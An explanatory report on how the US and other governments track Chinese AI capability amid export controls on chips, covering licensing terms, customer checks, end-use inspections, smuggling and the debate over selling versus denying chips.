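# How governments monitor foreign AI progress when trade in chips, models and computing is restricted

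## What governments want to know about foreign AI, and what limits their view

Governments monitor foreign AI to judge how capable another country's systems are, how fast they are improving and how that country uses them. The best-documented case is the United States monitoring China, its closest competitor, and China also monitors the United States. The task somewhat resembles estimating a rival's output of aircraft or missiles, except that private companies build most of the systems and the finished product is a computer file.

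Trade used to give governments some of this knowledge. A company that sells chips, rents out computing power or runs an AI service learns something about its customers, and its home government can ask what it knows. In October 2022 the United States began to cut those links with China. Beijing and the leading American AI companies have since cut others, and analysts disagree about how much this has limited what Washington can learn about Chinese AI.

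### Terms

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, chiefly those made by the American company Nvidia. Training is the long calculation that sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that warns of extreme risks from AI.

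Chips differ so much in speed that a bare count means little, so analysts convert a stock of chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 design, that would have the same peak arithmetic speed. The conversion helps in interpreting an American rule of November 2026, which sets a limit of 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of chip speed in US export law. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this limit to about 750 H100s, and VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates it to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The two figures agree if each newer chip is equivalent to roughly 2.3 H100s. Because H100e measures only peak speed, an H200 counts the same as an H100, although it has more memory and so handles large models better.

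An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, or weights, so anyone can download, run and test it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models startled American officials in early 2025, releases its models this way. Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a developer with limited compute gain some of the stronger model's abilities at low cost.

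### Four things to measure

How advanced China's AI is depends on at least four separate questions. A government may want to know what inputs China has, namely chips, electricity, money and skilled researchers, or how capable its best model is. It may care more about how China's armed forces and economy use AI, or about what China's leaders intend. An exact answer to one of these questions still leaves much uncertainty about the others.

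Inputs are the easiest to count, but they have been a poor guide to capability. In July 2025, AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* compared the two. The US commerce secretary had told Congress that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would make only 200,000 of them that year, and China had legally imported about a million weakened Nvidia chips the year before. Those numbers suggested that China was far behind, but the commentary found Chinese and American models fairly evenly matched on public benchmarks. Benchmarks can overstate a model's ability, so the match may have been less close than it looked, but nobody could have predicted it from the chip counts.

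A country's chip stock is an imprecise guide to its AI capability. Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute, and the estimates Barnett collects put the yearly saving anywhere from threefold to sixtyfold. Even an analyst who knew a rival's exact chip stock and last year's training requirements would be uncertain by a factor of 20 about how much the stock could do this year. Distillation adds to the uncertainty because part of a model's ability may come from somebody else's compute. Chips can also sit idle. AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips were unused, and suggests that state-owned firms may have bought some of them for political reasons.

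A strong model may not be widely used. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, it had to restrict access to its paid service. AI Frontiers presumes that it lacked the compute to meet demand. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smaller models, which do not need the most powerful hardware, gain value as companies adopt them for particular jobs. A country could therefore gain more economically from AI than its rivals even if its best model is weaker than theirs.

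Military use is harder still to infer, since an army can do a lot with a model well behind the frontier and has no reason to publish which one it uses. Public evidence is thin. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), an advocacy group that wants tougher measures against Beijing, cites a US report that the Chinese military still relies on American AI chips. This finding does not show how well the military's systems work.

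Intentions are the hardest thing to observe. China openly aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, but ambition and ability are weak evidence of each other. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, told a House committee in April 2026 that China's "ambitions outstrip its abilities" because it is short of capital, talent and semiconductors (Mahmood 2026, in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*). Beijing's decisions to grant or refuse permits for foreign chips are also weak evidence of its priorities. When it holds back chips that its own companies want, it may be putting self-sufficiency ahead of the race for the best model, or it may believe that domestic chips will soon be good enough to win that race.

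### What rests on the estimate

Export controls, the legal limits on selling a technology abroad, are the policy most vulnerable to misjudgments of foreign AI progress. They are meant to slow a rival, so judging whether they work requires an estimate of where the rival stands and a guess at where it would stand without them. AI Frontiers and Chatham House agree that the controls did not stop Chinese developers from building strong models. The AI Frontiers commentary credits the controls with a commanding American lead in hardware and expects access to advanced chips to stay critical, while Chatham House considers the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint outdated. They disagree about how tightly chips limit AI capability, which can only be settled by measuring both chip access and capability.

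Defence planners face a similar problem with less information. They have to estimate what an opponent's AI will be able to do in targeting, cyber operations or weapons design years before they encounter it. They risk being surprised if they underestimate it and spending money on the wrong programmes if they overestimate it.

The estimate also affects how fast a government lets its own companies go. The White House describes AI as a race in *America's AI Action Plan*, and in a race the estimated distance to the runner-up can be used to argue for speeding up or easing off. Barnett argues that a state that slows its own AI development alone risks falling behind, so lasting restraint of almost any kind needs some way for rivals to check on one another. He thinks this would be hard, because a state may refuse inspectors entry to military data centres or classified research programmes, and even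 an honest state would struggle to prove that it had no secret programme. Monitoring is easier in one respect, because few researchers can push the frontier forward and others might notice if a government recruited many of them into a hidden project.

### Who does the watching

US intelligence agencies have the widest remit and say the least in public. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, sees licence applications and investigates smuggling. It can sometimes give a definite answer when outsiders have only rumours. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that BIS enforcement chief David Peters told Congress in February 2026 that Nvidia had not yet sold China a single H200, two months after President Trump agreed to allow the sales. The Center for AI Standards and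 Innovation (CAISI), also in the Commerce Department, tests AI models, including Chinese ones. Its British counterpart is the government's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

Much of the rest comes from private researchers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes estimates of the world's AI chips and data centres, and Barnett relies on it for the finding that a fairly small number of large sites hold most AI computing power. Think tanks have documented chip smuggling. Outsiders sometimes notice developments before governments do. Oliver Guest of IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wrote in July 2025 that DeepSeek had surprised many policymakers, although some open sources had remarked on its importance months earlier. If he is right, the failure was more in getting information to the people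 who needed it than in collecting it.

Guest was welcoming an instruction in the Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025. The full text appears in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws and policies. Under the heading "Enable AI Adoption", it recommends that agencies "Prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" with possible consequences for national security. The work falls jointly to the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy, CAISI, the National Security Council and the White House science office. Related items are spread through the rest of the document:

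- The Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence are to keep updating their comparison of how far American, competitor and adversary security establishments have adopted AI.
- CAISI is to assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the spread of foreign systems and the state of international competition.
- The Commerce Department is to work with intelligence officials on enforcing chip controls, and to explore using location checks built into the chips.

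These are recommendations with no budget attached. IAPS staff pointed out at the time that CAISI, which the plan names 17 times, had no basis in statute.

The clearest public sample of the agencies' conclusions is the Annual Threat Assessment, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released on 18 March 2026. In it the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) calls China "the most capable competitor" in AI and says that it aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030. The agencies describe China as driving adoption at scale, at home and abroad, with the help of a large talent pool, extensive datasets, government money and foreign partnerships. Elsewhere they say Beijing is speeding up its efforts to depend less on the United States for semiconductors and AI. The assessment ranks China's capability, but its section on AI has no figure for how far Chinese models trail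 American ones or for China's compute. The agencies may well have such figures, since they offer policymakers further detail in a classified setting.

Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) points out that AI gets more space in the report than in the two previous editions. However, the agencies had already reported the 2030 goal in 2025.

### The restrictions since 2022

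American policy has tightened over the long run, with several reversals on the way.

- 2018 and 2019: Washington pressed the Netherlands to block the sale to China of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest chip circuits and which only the Dutch company ASML makes.
- October 2022: BIS restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the tools for making them. Japan and the Netherlands adopted similar limits on tools soon afterwards.
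- November 2023: BIS began to require a licence for sales of advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China, wherever in the world the buyer is. It restated the requirement on 31 May 2026, as Greenberg Traurig (2026), a law firm, reported.
- January 2025: the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips that also covered the weights of some models. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.
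- April 2025: the Trump administration banned even the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall within the earlier limits. It reversed course three months later, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*.
- December 2025: President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to China in return for a payment to the US government. BIS published the terms, which include a cap on volume and checks on buyers, on 15 January 2026.
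- November 2026: a new rule extended the controls to data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. It also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

Some commercial contact continued despite the restrictions. *U.S. Export Controls and China*, a September 2025 Congressional Research Service report by Karen Sutter, lists what China could still obtain, including some advanced chips under licence, computing from third parties, older chip technology, open-source technology and training for Chinese staff.

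American AI companies have added restrictions of their own. OpenAI cut off developers in China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. Their reasons are partly commercial and partly about security, but the restrictions reduce visibility either way, because fewer Chinese customers use the services openly under their own names.

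Beijing has meanwhile discouraged its companies from buying chips that Washington allows. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s, possibly under 200,000 in total, if they stated how many they wanted and why. In *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026), analysts said the aim was to temporarily ease a shortage of training compute without giving up on self-sufficiency. The first deliveries arrived in August under case-by-case import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*), and each buyer had to keep most of its US-approved allowance outside the mainland.

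By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Reuters in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia said on 17 November that it was no longer shipping chips of the H200's generation to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) puts its sales of that generation to Chinese customers at $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Nvidia did not say how much of that came from the H200, and nobody could tell from the total how many of the chips had reached a data centre on the mainland.

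## Four views on trade and visibility

The US government did not learn from licensed sales of H200s how many of the chips were running in data centres in mainland China, and people who want to know more about Chinese AI disagree about how to respond. Some would sell more, because they think a supplier learns about its customers. Others would stop selling and rely on intelligence agencies and technical experts for monitoring. Another group would sell only to buyers who accept monitoring. A few believe that rivals will never learn enough from outside and must agree to let each other check.

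Most of the American debate over chips is mainly about issues like market share, military risk and how quickly China will replace foreign suppliers. Knowledge of China's AI progress tends to come up as a side benefit, if at all. Some of the strongest arguments for each position on visibility therefore come from people who were arguing about those other issues.

### Keep selling

Paul Triolo, who leads technology policy work at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, makes the visibility argument most plainly. His early 2026 essay, *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, takes its title from the phrase that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, used for guarding a few critical technologies very strictly. Triolo thinks the restrictions now cover many technologies. One of the drawbacks he lists is that American firms see less of China's chip and AI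 industries. The controls limit what Americans may do for Chinese chipmakers, so American companies had to pull their staff out of Chinese chip factories. Triolo says this "drastically reduced the visibility" that the leading firms had into Chinese chipmaking and toolmaking.

An engineer who installs and repairs machines on a factory floor can tell which ones are running, how often they fail and what the customer wants next. Few outsiders can learn this from press releases or satellite photographs.

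Triolo also says that every Chinese factory that cannot buy American tools becomes an incubator for Chinese toolmakers. Michael Daugherty, who runs the Cyber Education Foundation, makes a similar point about AI as a whole in a commentary for RealClearMarkets (2026). He thinks restrictions have encouraged supply chains outside American influence, and that developers who have rebuilt their software around other chips rarely come back. He writes that while rivals still rely on American chips and software, "Washington retains visibility, influence, and the ability to shape global standards."

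In the strongest version of this view, Washington gets some information from each sale it allows, and when it refuses a sale, the order goes to a supplier whose records it cannot see. The loss of information also grows over time, because a Chinese supplier that wins a customer will probably keep it.

Triolo's best example has limited bearing on chip sales because it concerns factory staff, and finished chips are sold without a resident engineer. Resuming those sales would not restore what American toolmakers lost when their staff went home. Daugherty does not describe what Washington would see. Triolo also recommends that enforcement officials stop spending resources on smuggled older chips, a group in which he includes the H200. That would save resources, but officials would know less about where those chips end up.

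### Dependence is a different argument

Neither Triolo nor Daugherty speaks for the US government. The two best-known advocates of selling chips to China are Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser until earlier in 2026 and now co-chairs his council of science advisers. They mainly argue that sales keep China dependent on American technology.

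*Steelmanning Trump's Backflip on Nvidia Sales to China*, an article in the Taipei technology newsletter Culpium, sets out the case for these sales before rejecting it. The argument is roughly that Chinese internet companies want the best chips, so if Nvidia can sell to them, they will buy less from Huawei and other local firms. Those firms will then have less money for research and fall further behind. On this view, Chinese developers will also keep writing software for CUDA, the Nvidia programming platform on which most AI systems run, and switching away from it is slow and costly. Washington can then threaten to withdraw CUDA whenever it wants something from Beijing, and the revenue from the chips goes to an American company.

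Triolo attributes a blunter version to Sacks and Huang, who he says want to keep Chinese developers "addicted" to parts of the American technology stack. Huang has made the market-share case many times. In May 2026, Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* quoted him saying that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence". Seven months later, after a scandal over his relationship with a former executive of a customer that may have diverted chips to China, he told lawmakers that a total ban would push China to build up its own industry, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

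Nvidia's Jensen Huang has an obvious financial interest, having valued China's AI market at $50 billion. Brown (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*, reported that Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, skipped a meeting with Huang in December 2025 because he did not think Huang was an objective source on the question.

Dependence and visibility are easy to confuse because both are reasons for the same policy, but one can exist without the other. A Chinese laboratory that trains on smuggled Nvidia chips depends on CUDA as much as a licensed buyer does, but Nvidia and Washington may not know that it has them. Conversely, a visiting engineer may learn a great deal in a factory that could easily operate without American machines.

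The two aims can also conflict. Dependence gives Washington leverage only if it is prepared to cut off the supply, and doing so would end whatever visibility the sales had given it.

Most of the leading statements on both sides leave out visibility. Culpium omits it from what is meant to be the best possible case for selling. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang gives three principles: the world should build on American technology, America should get the best chips first and in the largest numbers, and open models matter. None concerns learning what China is doing. ITIF, a Washington think tank that wants looser controls, bases its argument in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) on the damage controls do to American economic and security interests.

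Opponents seldom answer the visibility argument either, presumably because they seldom hear it. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) rebuts five arguments for selling, the last of which is that sales keep China dependent on American technology. It says Beijing will never let market access turn into leverage, and state guidance warned Chinese firms against relying on American chips even after Washington had licensed the H20. Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China’s AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* calls the hope of keeping China dependent "fanciful". Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* adds that China knows Washington could cut off its supply at any time, so a pause in the controls will not stop it from subsidising its own chipmakers. These are good objections to the dependence argument, but even if all of them are right, a seller might still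 learn something useful about its customers.

The public case for selling chips to China is mostly that sales keep it dependent on American technology. The argument that sales give the United States visibility into Chinese AI comes from a consultant and a few commentators. Triolo writes that supporters of limited H200 sales see continued engagement as a way to preserve American "insight" into China's AI industry, but he does not name an official who says this.

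### Deny, and watch by other means

Some oppose selling chips to China because the chips would help Chinese developers advance. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, makes this case most fully in *2028* (2026). It argues that China has excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but not enough compute. More compute would let Chinese developers train larger models and run more of the experiments through which developers learn to use compute more efficiently. Anthropic thinks that stricter controls, together with action against distillation, could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain commercially if Washington followed its advice.

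The Asia Society published both Triolo's essay and a reply that looks at the chips needed to serve customers. According to the reply, the Chinese developer Zhipu had so little computing power that it cut daily sign-ups for its coding product to a fifth of their earlier level. If companies like Zhipu could buy H200s, they could serve more users abroad, and Huawei could export chips that it now has to sell at home. The reply answers Triolo's points about self-sufficiency and market share, but not his point about visibility.

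If sales reveal little about foreign AI progress, this camp could give them up without losing much visibility. Its members rarely make this argument outright, and the best support for it comes from Huang. He told senators that chips reach China "from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). A seller that far from the final user can hardly report what the user is building.

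FDD raises the further problem that Chinese law and procurement rules press foreign firms to hand over technical details, move work into China or form joint ventures, and that Chinese customers can study what they buy. A presence in the Chinese market therefore also helps Beijing learn about the American seller. Beijing may learn more than the American side does, since the Chinese state can compel both buyer and seller to disclose information.

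Denying China advanced chips has support in both parties. In the *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, opens the hearing by demanding that any door for advanced chips into China "must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, accused Huang of endangering national security for profit. Both complained about chips leaking to China, but neither asked in their opening remarks what the United States might learn from legal sales.

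This side looks to the intelligence agencies to replace whatever information the sales revealed. *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement with Intelligence* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes placing intelligence specialists beside the lawyers and engineers at BIS, which it describes as chronically short of staff and money. The CIA and the National Security Agency already know how to find and follow targets, and CAISI has technical staff, but CNAS thinks these skills are scattered across the government and underused. It attributes this more to officials not having settled the policy trade-offs than to a lack of technical ability.

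CNAS wants this monitoring mainly to enforce the controls. Monitoring would show who is using the chips and how, which would help officials write better rules, but it would not directly measure how good China's models are. CNAS expects that even close monitoring would not fully offset the risk from selling more chips.

Restricting trade also makes monitoring harder, because a company that cannot buy chips openly may smuggle them or rent computing through an intermediary, and it then has good reason to hide its name. Anthropic estimates that American systems are currently "at least several months ahead" but calls such estimates necessarily uncertain.

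### Sell on conditions that make use observable

The seller or its government can require information as a condition of sale, even if the sale itself would reveal little, and a buyer who badly wants the chips may agree. Triolo's preferred policy comes close to this. He would let the limit on chip performance rise as technology improves and attach "guardrails and transparency mechanisms" to what China may buy.

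The H200 terms of January 2026 work partly in this way. According to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026), which supports the looser policy, the terms cap exports to China at half of what Nvidia sells to American customers, require a 25% payment to the US government, and require the seller to verify who its customer is, known as a know-your-customer (KYC) check, to keep the chips from military users.

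The November rule on remote access requires more records. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains how an exporter without a licence can show that it did not know its chips were going to a data centre the rule covers. The exporter must collect and keep records of the data centre's KYC checks, including whether any customers are ultimately Chinese-owned. If the data centre refuses to provide them, the exporter must resolve the matter before shipping. After the sale, a data centre that starts renting to a restricted company needs permission for the chips it already has.

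The rule may face a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. The announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which the law firm reads as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it.

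The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would add another kind of information by making companies verify that exported AI chips stay where their licences allow. Sanders, an analyst, tells The Cipher Brief that this could make smuggling negligible if Washington had the political will. In his Senate statement, Huang presents Nvidia's existing tool, Fleet Intelligence, as a way to detect and prevent smuggling.

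A KYC check gives a customer's name and a location check gives a place, but neither shows whether the chips are being used to train a frontier model, to answer customers' questions or not at all. Finding that out would require reports from the buyer or a record of what the chips had done, and buyers would resist both much more strongly.

People also want the checks for opposite reasons. Triolo would use conditions to keep the Chinese market open. Sanders and the Asia Society reply support location checks as a way to keep chips out of China. The reply also argues that Washington could relax its rules for places such as Abu Dhabi and Singapore if it knew that chips stayed there. Members of Congress who support location checks therefore do not necessarily support conditional sales to China.

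Triolo himself doubts that Beijing would let its companies meet some of the H200 conditions, such as revealing their customers. Chatham House extends its doubts about chips as a chokepoint to the Chip Security Act. According to *Was Jensen Taken Out Over Open Source?* (2026), published on the partisan site Freedom Bunker, Nvidia's security chief has called kill switches and back doors in chips a gift to hackers. A location check only reports where a chip is, while a kill switch disables it, but a buyer who distrusts the seller may not believe that the chip contains only the check.

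The same site quotes Sacks accusing AI safety groups of wanting the government to control every chip and spy on users through back doors. One of the most prominent advocates of selling is therefore hostile to some of the tools that might help governments learn from sales.

### Agree on verification

Sales, with or without conditions, show a government only what was sold. If China trains a model on Huawei chips in a Chinese data centre, no American export record or KYC check will show it. Intelligence agencies might find the data centre, but they would have more trouble establishing what its chips were doing.

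Barnett argues most directly for agreed checks, which he sees as a condition for lasting restraint between rivals. Outside estimates of a rival's progress are a weak basis for restraint because each side has to allow for what it might have missed, which gives it a reason to keep advancing its own AI. An agreement could give each side evidence that the other had consented to provide.

Far more people call for cooperation than for verification. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *An open letter to David Sacks*, suggests that the United States consider working with China on AI for the global good, but does not discuss inspections. Triolo wants official channels on AI governance, to reduce miscalculation. Anthropic supports talks between safety experts in the two countries and expects them to go best if the United States has a large lead.

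That last expectation differs from Barnett's position. Anthropic sees a lead as a source of bargaining power, but the country behind might see an agreement struck at that moment as a way to keep it behind, and so refuse to open its data centres. If the two countries were level, each would have more to fear from the other's cheating and perhaps more to gain from a deal. But they would also be under the most pressure to rush, which is the danger Anthropic emphasises.

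The practical obstacle is getting access for inspectors. A state that does not want its companies to name their customers to an American chip seller is unlikely to admit American inspectors, and Washington would hardly be more willing to admit Chinese ones.

### What would change their minds

Much of the disagreement is about what a seller learns after delivery. Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* reports that Huang told the Senate committee that Nvidia sees very little beyond its direct customers. That weakens the case for selling, but it mostly applies to chips that passed through several intermediaries, and Nvidia might see more of what a licensed Chinese buyer does. If Nvidia's records on its H200 customers contained nothing beyond a delivery address, Triolo's side would have little basis left for its argument about chips. Opponents of sales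 would have to reconsider if officials had learned of a new Chinese computing cluster or model from such records before it became public. Supporters of conditions on sales need evidence that Chinese buyers will accept them and report truthfully. If every large buyer refused, their policy would give officials nothing to observe.

Whether other signals can replace sales records depends on their accuracy. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) describes how SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry, used customs statistics to trace restricted servers into China through Southeast Asia. Denial would look much safer if such estimates, made without the seller's help, matched figures that companies or courts later disclosed. Repeated large errors would strengthen the case for selling, especially with reporting duties. But customs records depend on trade, so this method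 would reveal less as China relied more on chips made at home.

Relying on outside monitoring means assuming that a large AI project is hard to hide. If investigators discovered a Chinese site with tens of thousands of chips only years after it opened, confidence in denial plus intelligence would fall. If the site ran on Huawei chips, advocates of selling could argue that the cut-off had driven the work out of sight. A record of finding such sites within months would weaken that argument. It would also weaken the case for verification in one way, since governments would have less need of a rival's consent to see its data centres, but strengthen it in another, since they could trust an agreement more if they could catch violations quickly.

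People also disagree about how large an error policymakers can tolerate, which depends on how fast AI is advancing. Sullivan and Tal Feldman argued in January 2026 that much of chip policy depends on whether progress accelerates towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at every mental task, or levels off. Brookings, which reported their argument, concluded in February that progress had levelled off and that strict controls had lost much of their purpose. But Anthropic reported in a May paper that a new model, Mythos Preview, had helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau.

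An error of six months is about as large as Anthropic's estimate of today's lead, and a quarter to half of the lead it hopes for. If a new model can change the balance in cyber operations within weeks, as Anthropic expects, governments need a more accurate estimate than that, and the case for both strict denial and verification is stronger. Triolo sees no evidence that any army has gained a decisive new capability from an advanced generative model. If that stays true as models improve, a rough estimate may be good enough, and the economic case for selling becomes harder to dismiss. A proven case would be strong evidence against his view. Huang may need the least precision. He told CNN in 2025 that he did not think it mattered in the end who got there first (quoted in Woodhouse, *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*).

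## What a seller of chips learns about the buyer

Nvidia and the US government know most about an AI chip when a customer orders it. They know less at each later step, and usually very little once it is running in a data centre.

### The order

Nvidia designs its chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. Server makers then build them into machines that typically hold eight chips, and many customers buy from a server maker or distributor. Nvidia knows its direct customer's name, the quantity, the price and a delivery address. It may know who will use the chips only because a distributor gave it a name.

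When a sale needs a licence, the government sees this information too and can ask for more. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule that opened the way for H200 sales to China, an exporter has to give BIS:

- figures showing that exports stay under the cap of half of American sales, which the rule measures in processing performance
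- evidence that the sale will not delay American orders or use up factory capacity that American customers need
- a description of how the buyer screens its own customers and guards its site
- a list of any companies from China, Macau and six other countries, including Russia and Iran, that will rent the chips over the internet
- if the buyer rents out computing, confirmation that it will not pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees

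An independent American laboratory also has to confirm each shipment's performance before it leaves the United States, and can do this by testing a sample it chooses from each batch. Because every licensed chip passes through American territory, officials can know exactly how many leave the country.

The list of renters and the condition on weights come closest to revealing who is developing AI with the chips, but both depend on what the Chinese buyer tells the exporter. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), Tang and Tran of the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, expect the conditions to be hard to audit once the chips are in China. Companies can move chips after import and hide their owners behind shell companies, and the line between civilian and military users is blurred. The rule also doesn't require anyone to report how heavily the chips are used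 or which models they are training.

### Licensed chips and delivered chips

Licences were a poor guide to how many chips China received. Insider.gr's *Κίνα*, relaying Reuters, put Chinese companies' orders in January 2026 at more than 2 million H200s. Beijing had just allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy over 400,000 in total. Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that by mid-May the US had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 each, but none had received any. Two months later Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

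ByteDance and Tencent received about 20,000 chips in August, roughly 5% of what Beijing had approved in January and 1% of the reported orders. An analyst who counted American licences in May would have estimated that China had up to 750,000 new chips.

Beijing had several reasons for holding purchases back. It wanted to protect demand for Chinese chips, and Tang and Tran cite reports that it tied some import approvals to purchases of domestic chips under a "70:30" ratio. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI*, it also reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities because the H200s pass through the United States on their way to China, the same stopover that lets Washington count them. Tang and Tran add that strict customer checks raise counterintelligence worries in the buying country and give it another reason to rely on its own chips.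 A source told Reuters that changes on the American side also played a part, but it is unclear what they were.

The chips that Beijing kept in Hong Kong were of limited use there. The Tom's Hardware article *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* calculates that the roughly 500,000 H200s Nvidia was holding in August would draw about 625 megawatts, more than the 581 megawatts of all Hong Kong's data centres combined.

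Chinese officials made each company justify its order, so they probably know more about the planned use of these American chips than the US government, which licensed their sale.

### Support and accounts

After delivery, a seller learns most from technical support. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) obtained Nvidia's records on DeepSeek, and its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, described them in a letter to the commerce secretary. Nvidia staff had helped DeepSeek fit its algorithms and software to the H800, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for China after the first controls. According to an internal Nvidia report, fully training DeepSeek's V3 model took only 2.788 million hours of H800 time, less than American developers typically use for a model of that class.

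Moolenaar was arguing that Nvidia had strengthened a rival, and he quotes only short extracts. Still, the records suggest that some Nvidia employees understood in detail how a leading Chinese developer trained its models. The training figure was public, though, because DeepSeek published it in its technical report on V3 in December 2024. The figure also does not show how many chips DeepSeek had, since about 2,000 chips could do that much work in two months and 10,000 could do it in 12 days.

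The letter gives no sign that Nvidia told the government any of this before the committee asked. The support work did not reveal military use. Nvidia treated DeepSeek, which was not on any American blacklist, as an ordinary civilian customer. Evidence that Chinese military units were using DeepSeek's models came later, from procurement records collected by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group.

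Nvidia's financial filings reveal less about where its chips go. Its accounts for the year to January 2025 attribute 18% of revenue to Singapore because customers handled their invoices there, but goods shipped to Singapore brought in less than 2%. A reader who took the 18% as a measure of shipments could place billions of dollars' worth of chips in the wrong country.

### End-use checks

US officials can sometimes visit a buyer to carry out an end-use check. They do this before BIS decides on a licence, or after delivery to confirm that the goods are there and that the buyer is using them as agreed. Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks* explains that the buyer first receives a letter naming the transactions in question, so it has some warning.

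The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 of them after delivery, according to its *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*. Export control officers, the BIS staff stationed at American embassies and consulates, did about 88% of the checks. According to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*, these officers work in only seven overseas locations. Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* reports that BIS asked in April 2026 for money to post 40 more abroad.

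Checks in China and Hong Kong are rare. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 checks after delivery between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, against 9.35 million exports, or about one check for every 14,500 exports. The ratio makes the coverage look worse than it is, because the total includes every kind of export and BIS chooses to check shipments it considers risky.

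The audit found more serious problems with follow-up. BIS's records still listed 99 of the 642 checks as open, and 23 of those had never taken place. In another 13 cases, BIS had not put a buyer on its watch list after the buyer failed a check or officers could not complete one. Managers learned of the missed and overdue checks only from the auditors. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations.

A host government can also refuse an end-use check. China's commerce ministry long obstructed these checks, and BIS official Kevin Kurland said Beijing allowed none for more than two years before October 2022, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). The auditors list 62 to 84 checks a year for that period, presumably because their figures include Hong Kong and checks that BIS opened but could not carry out.

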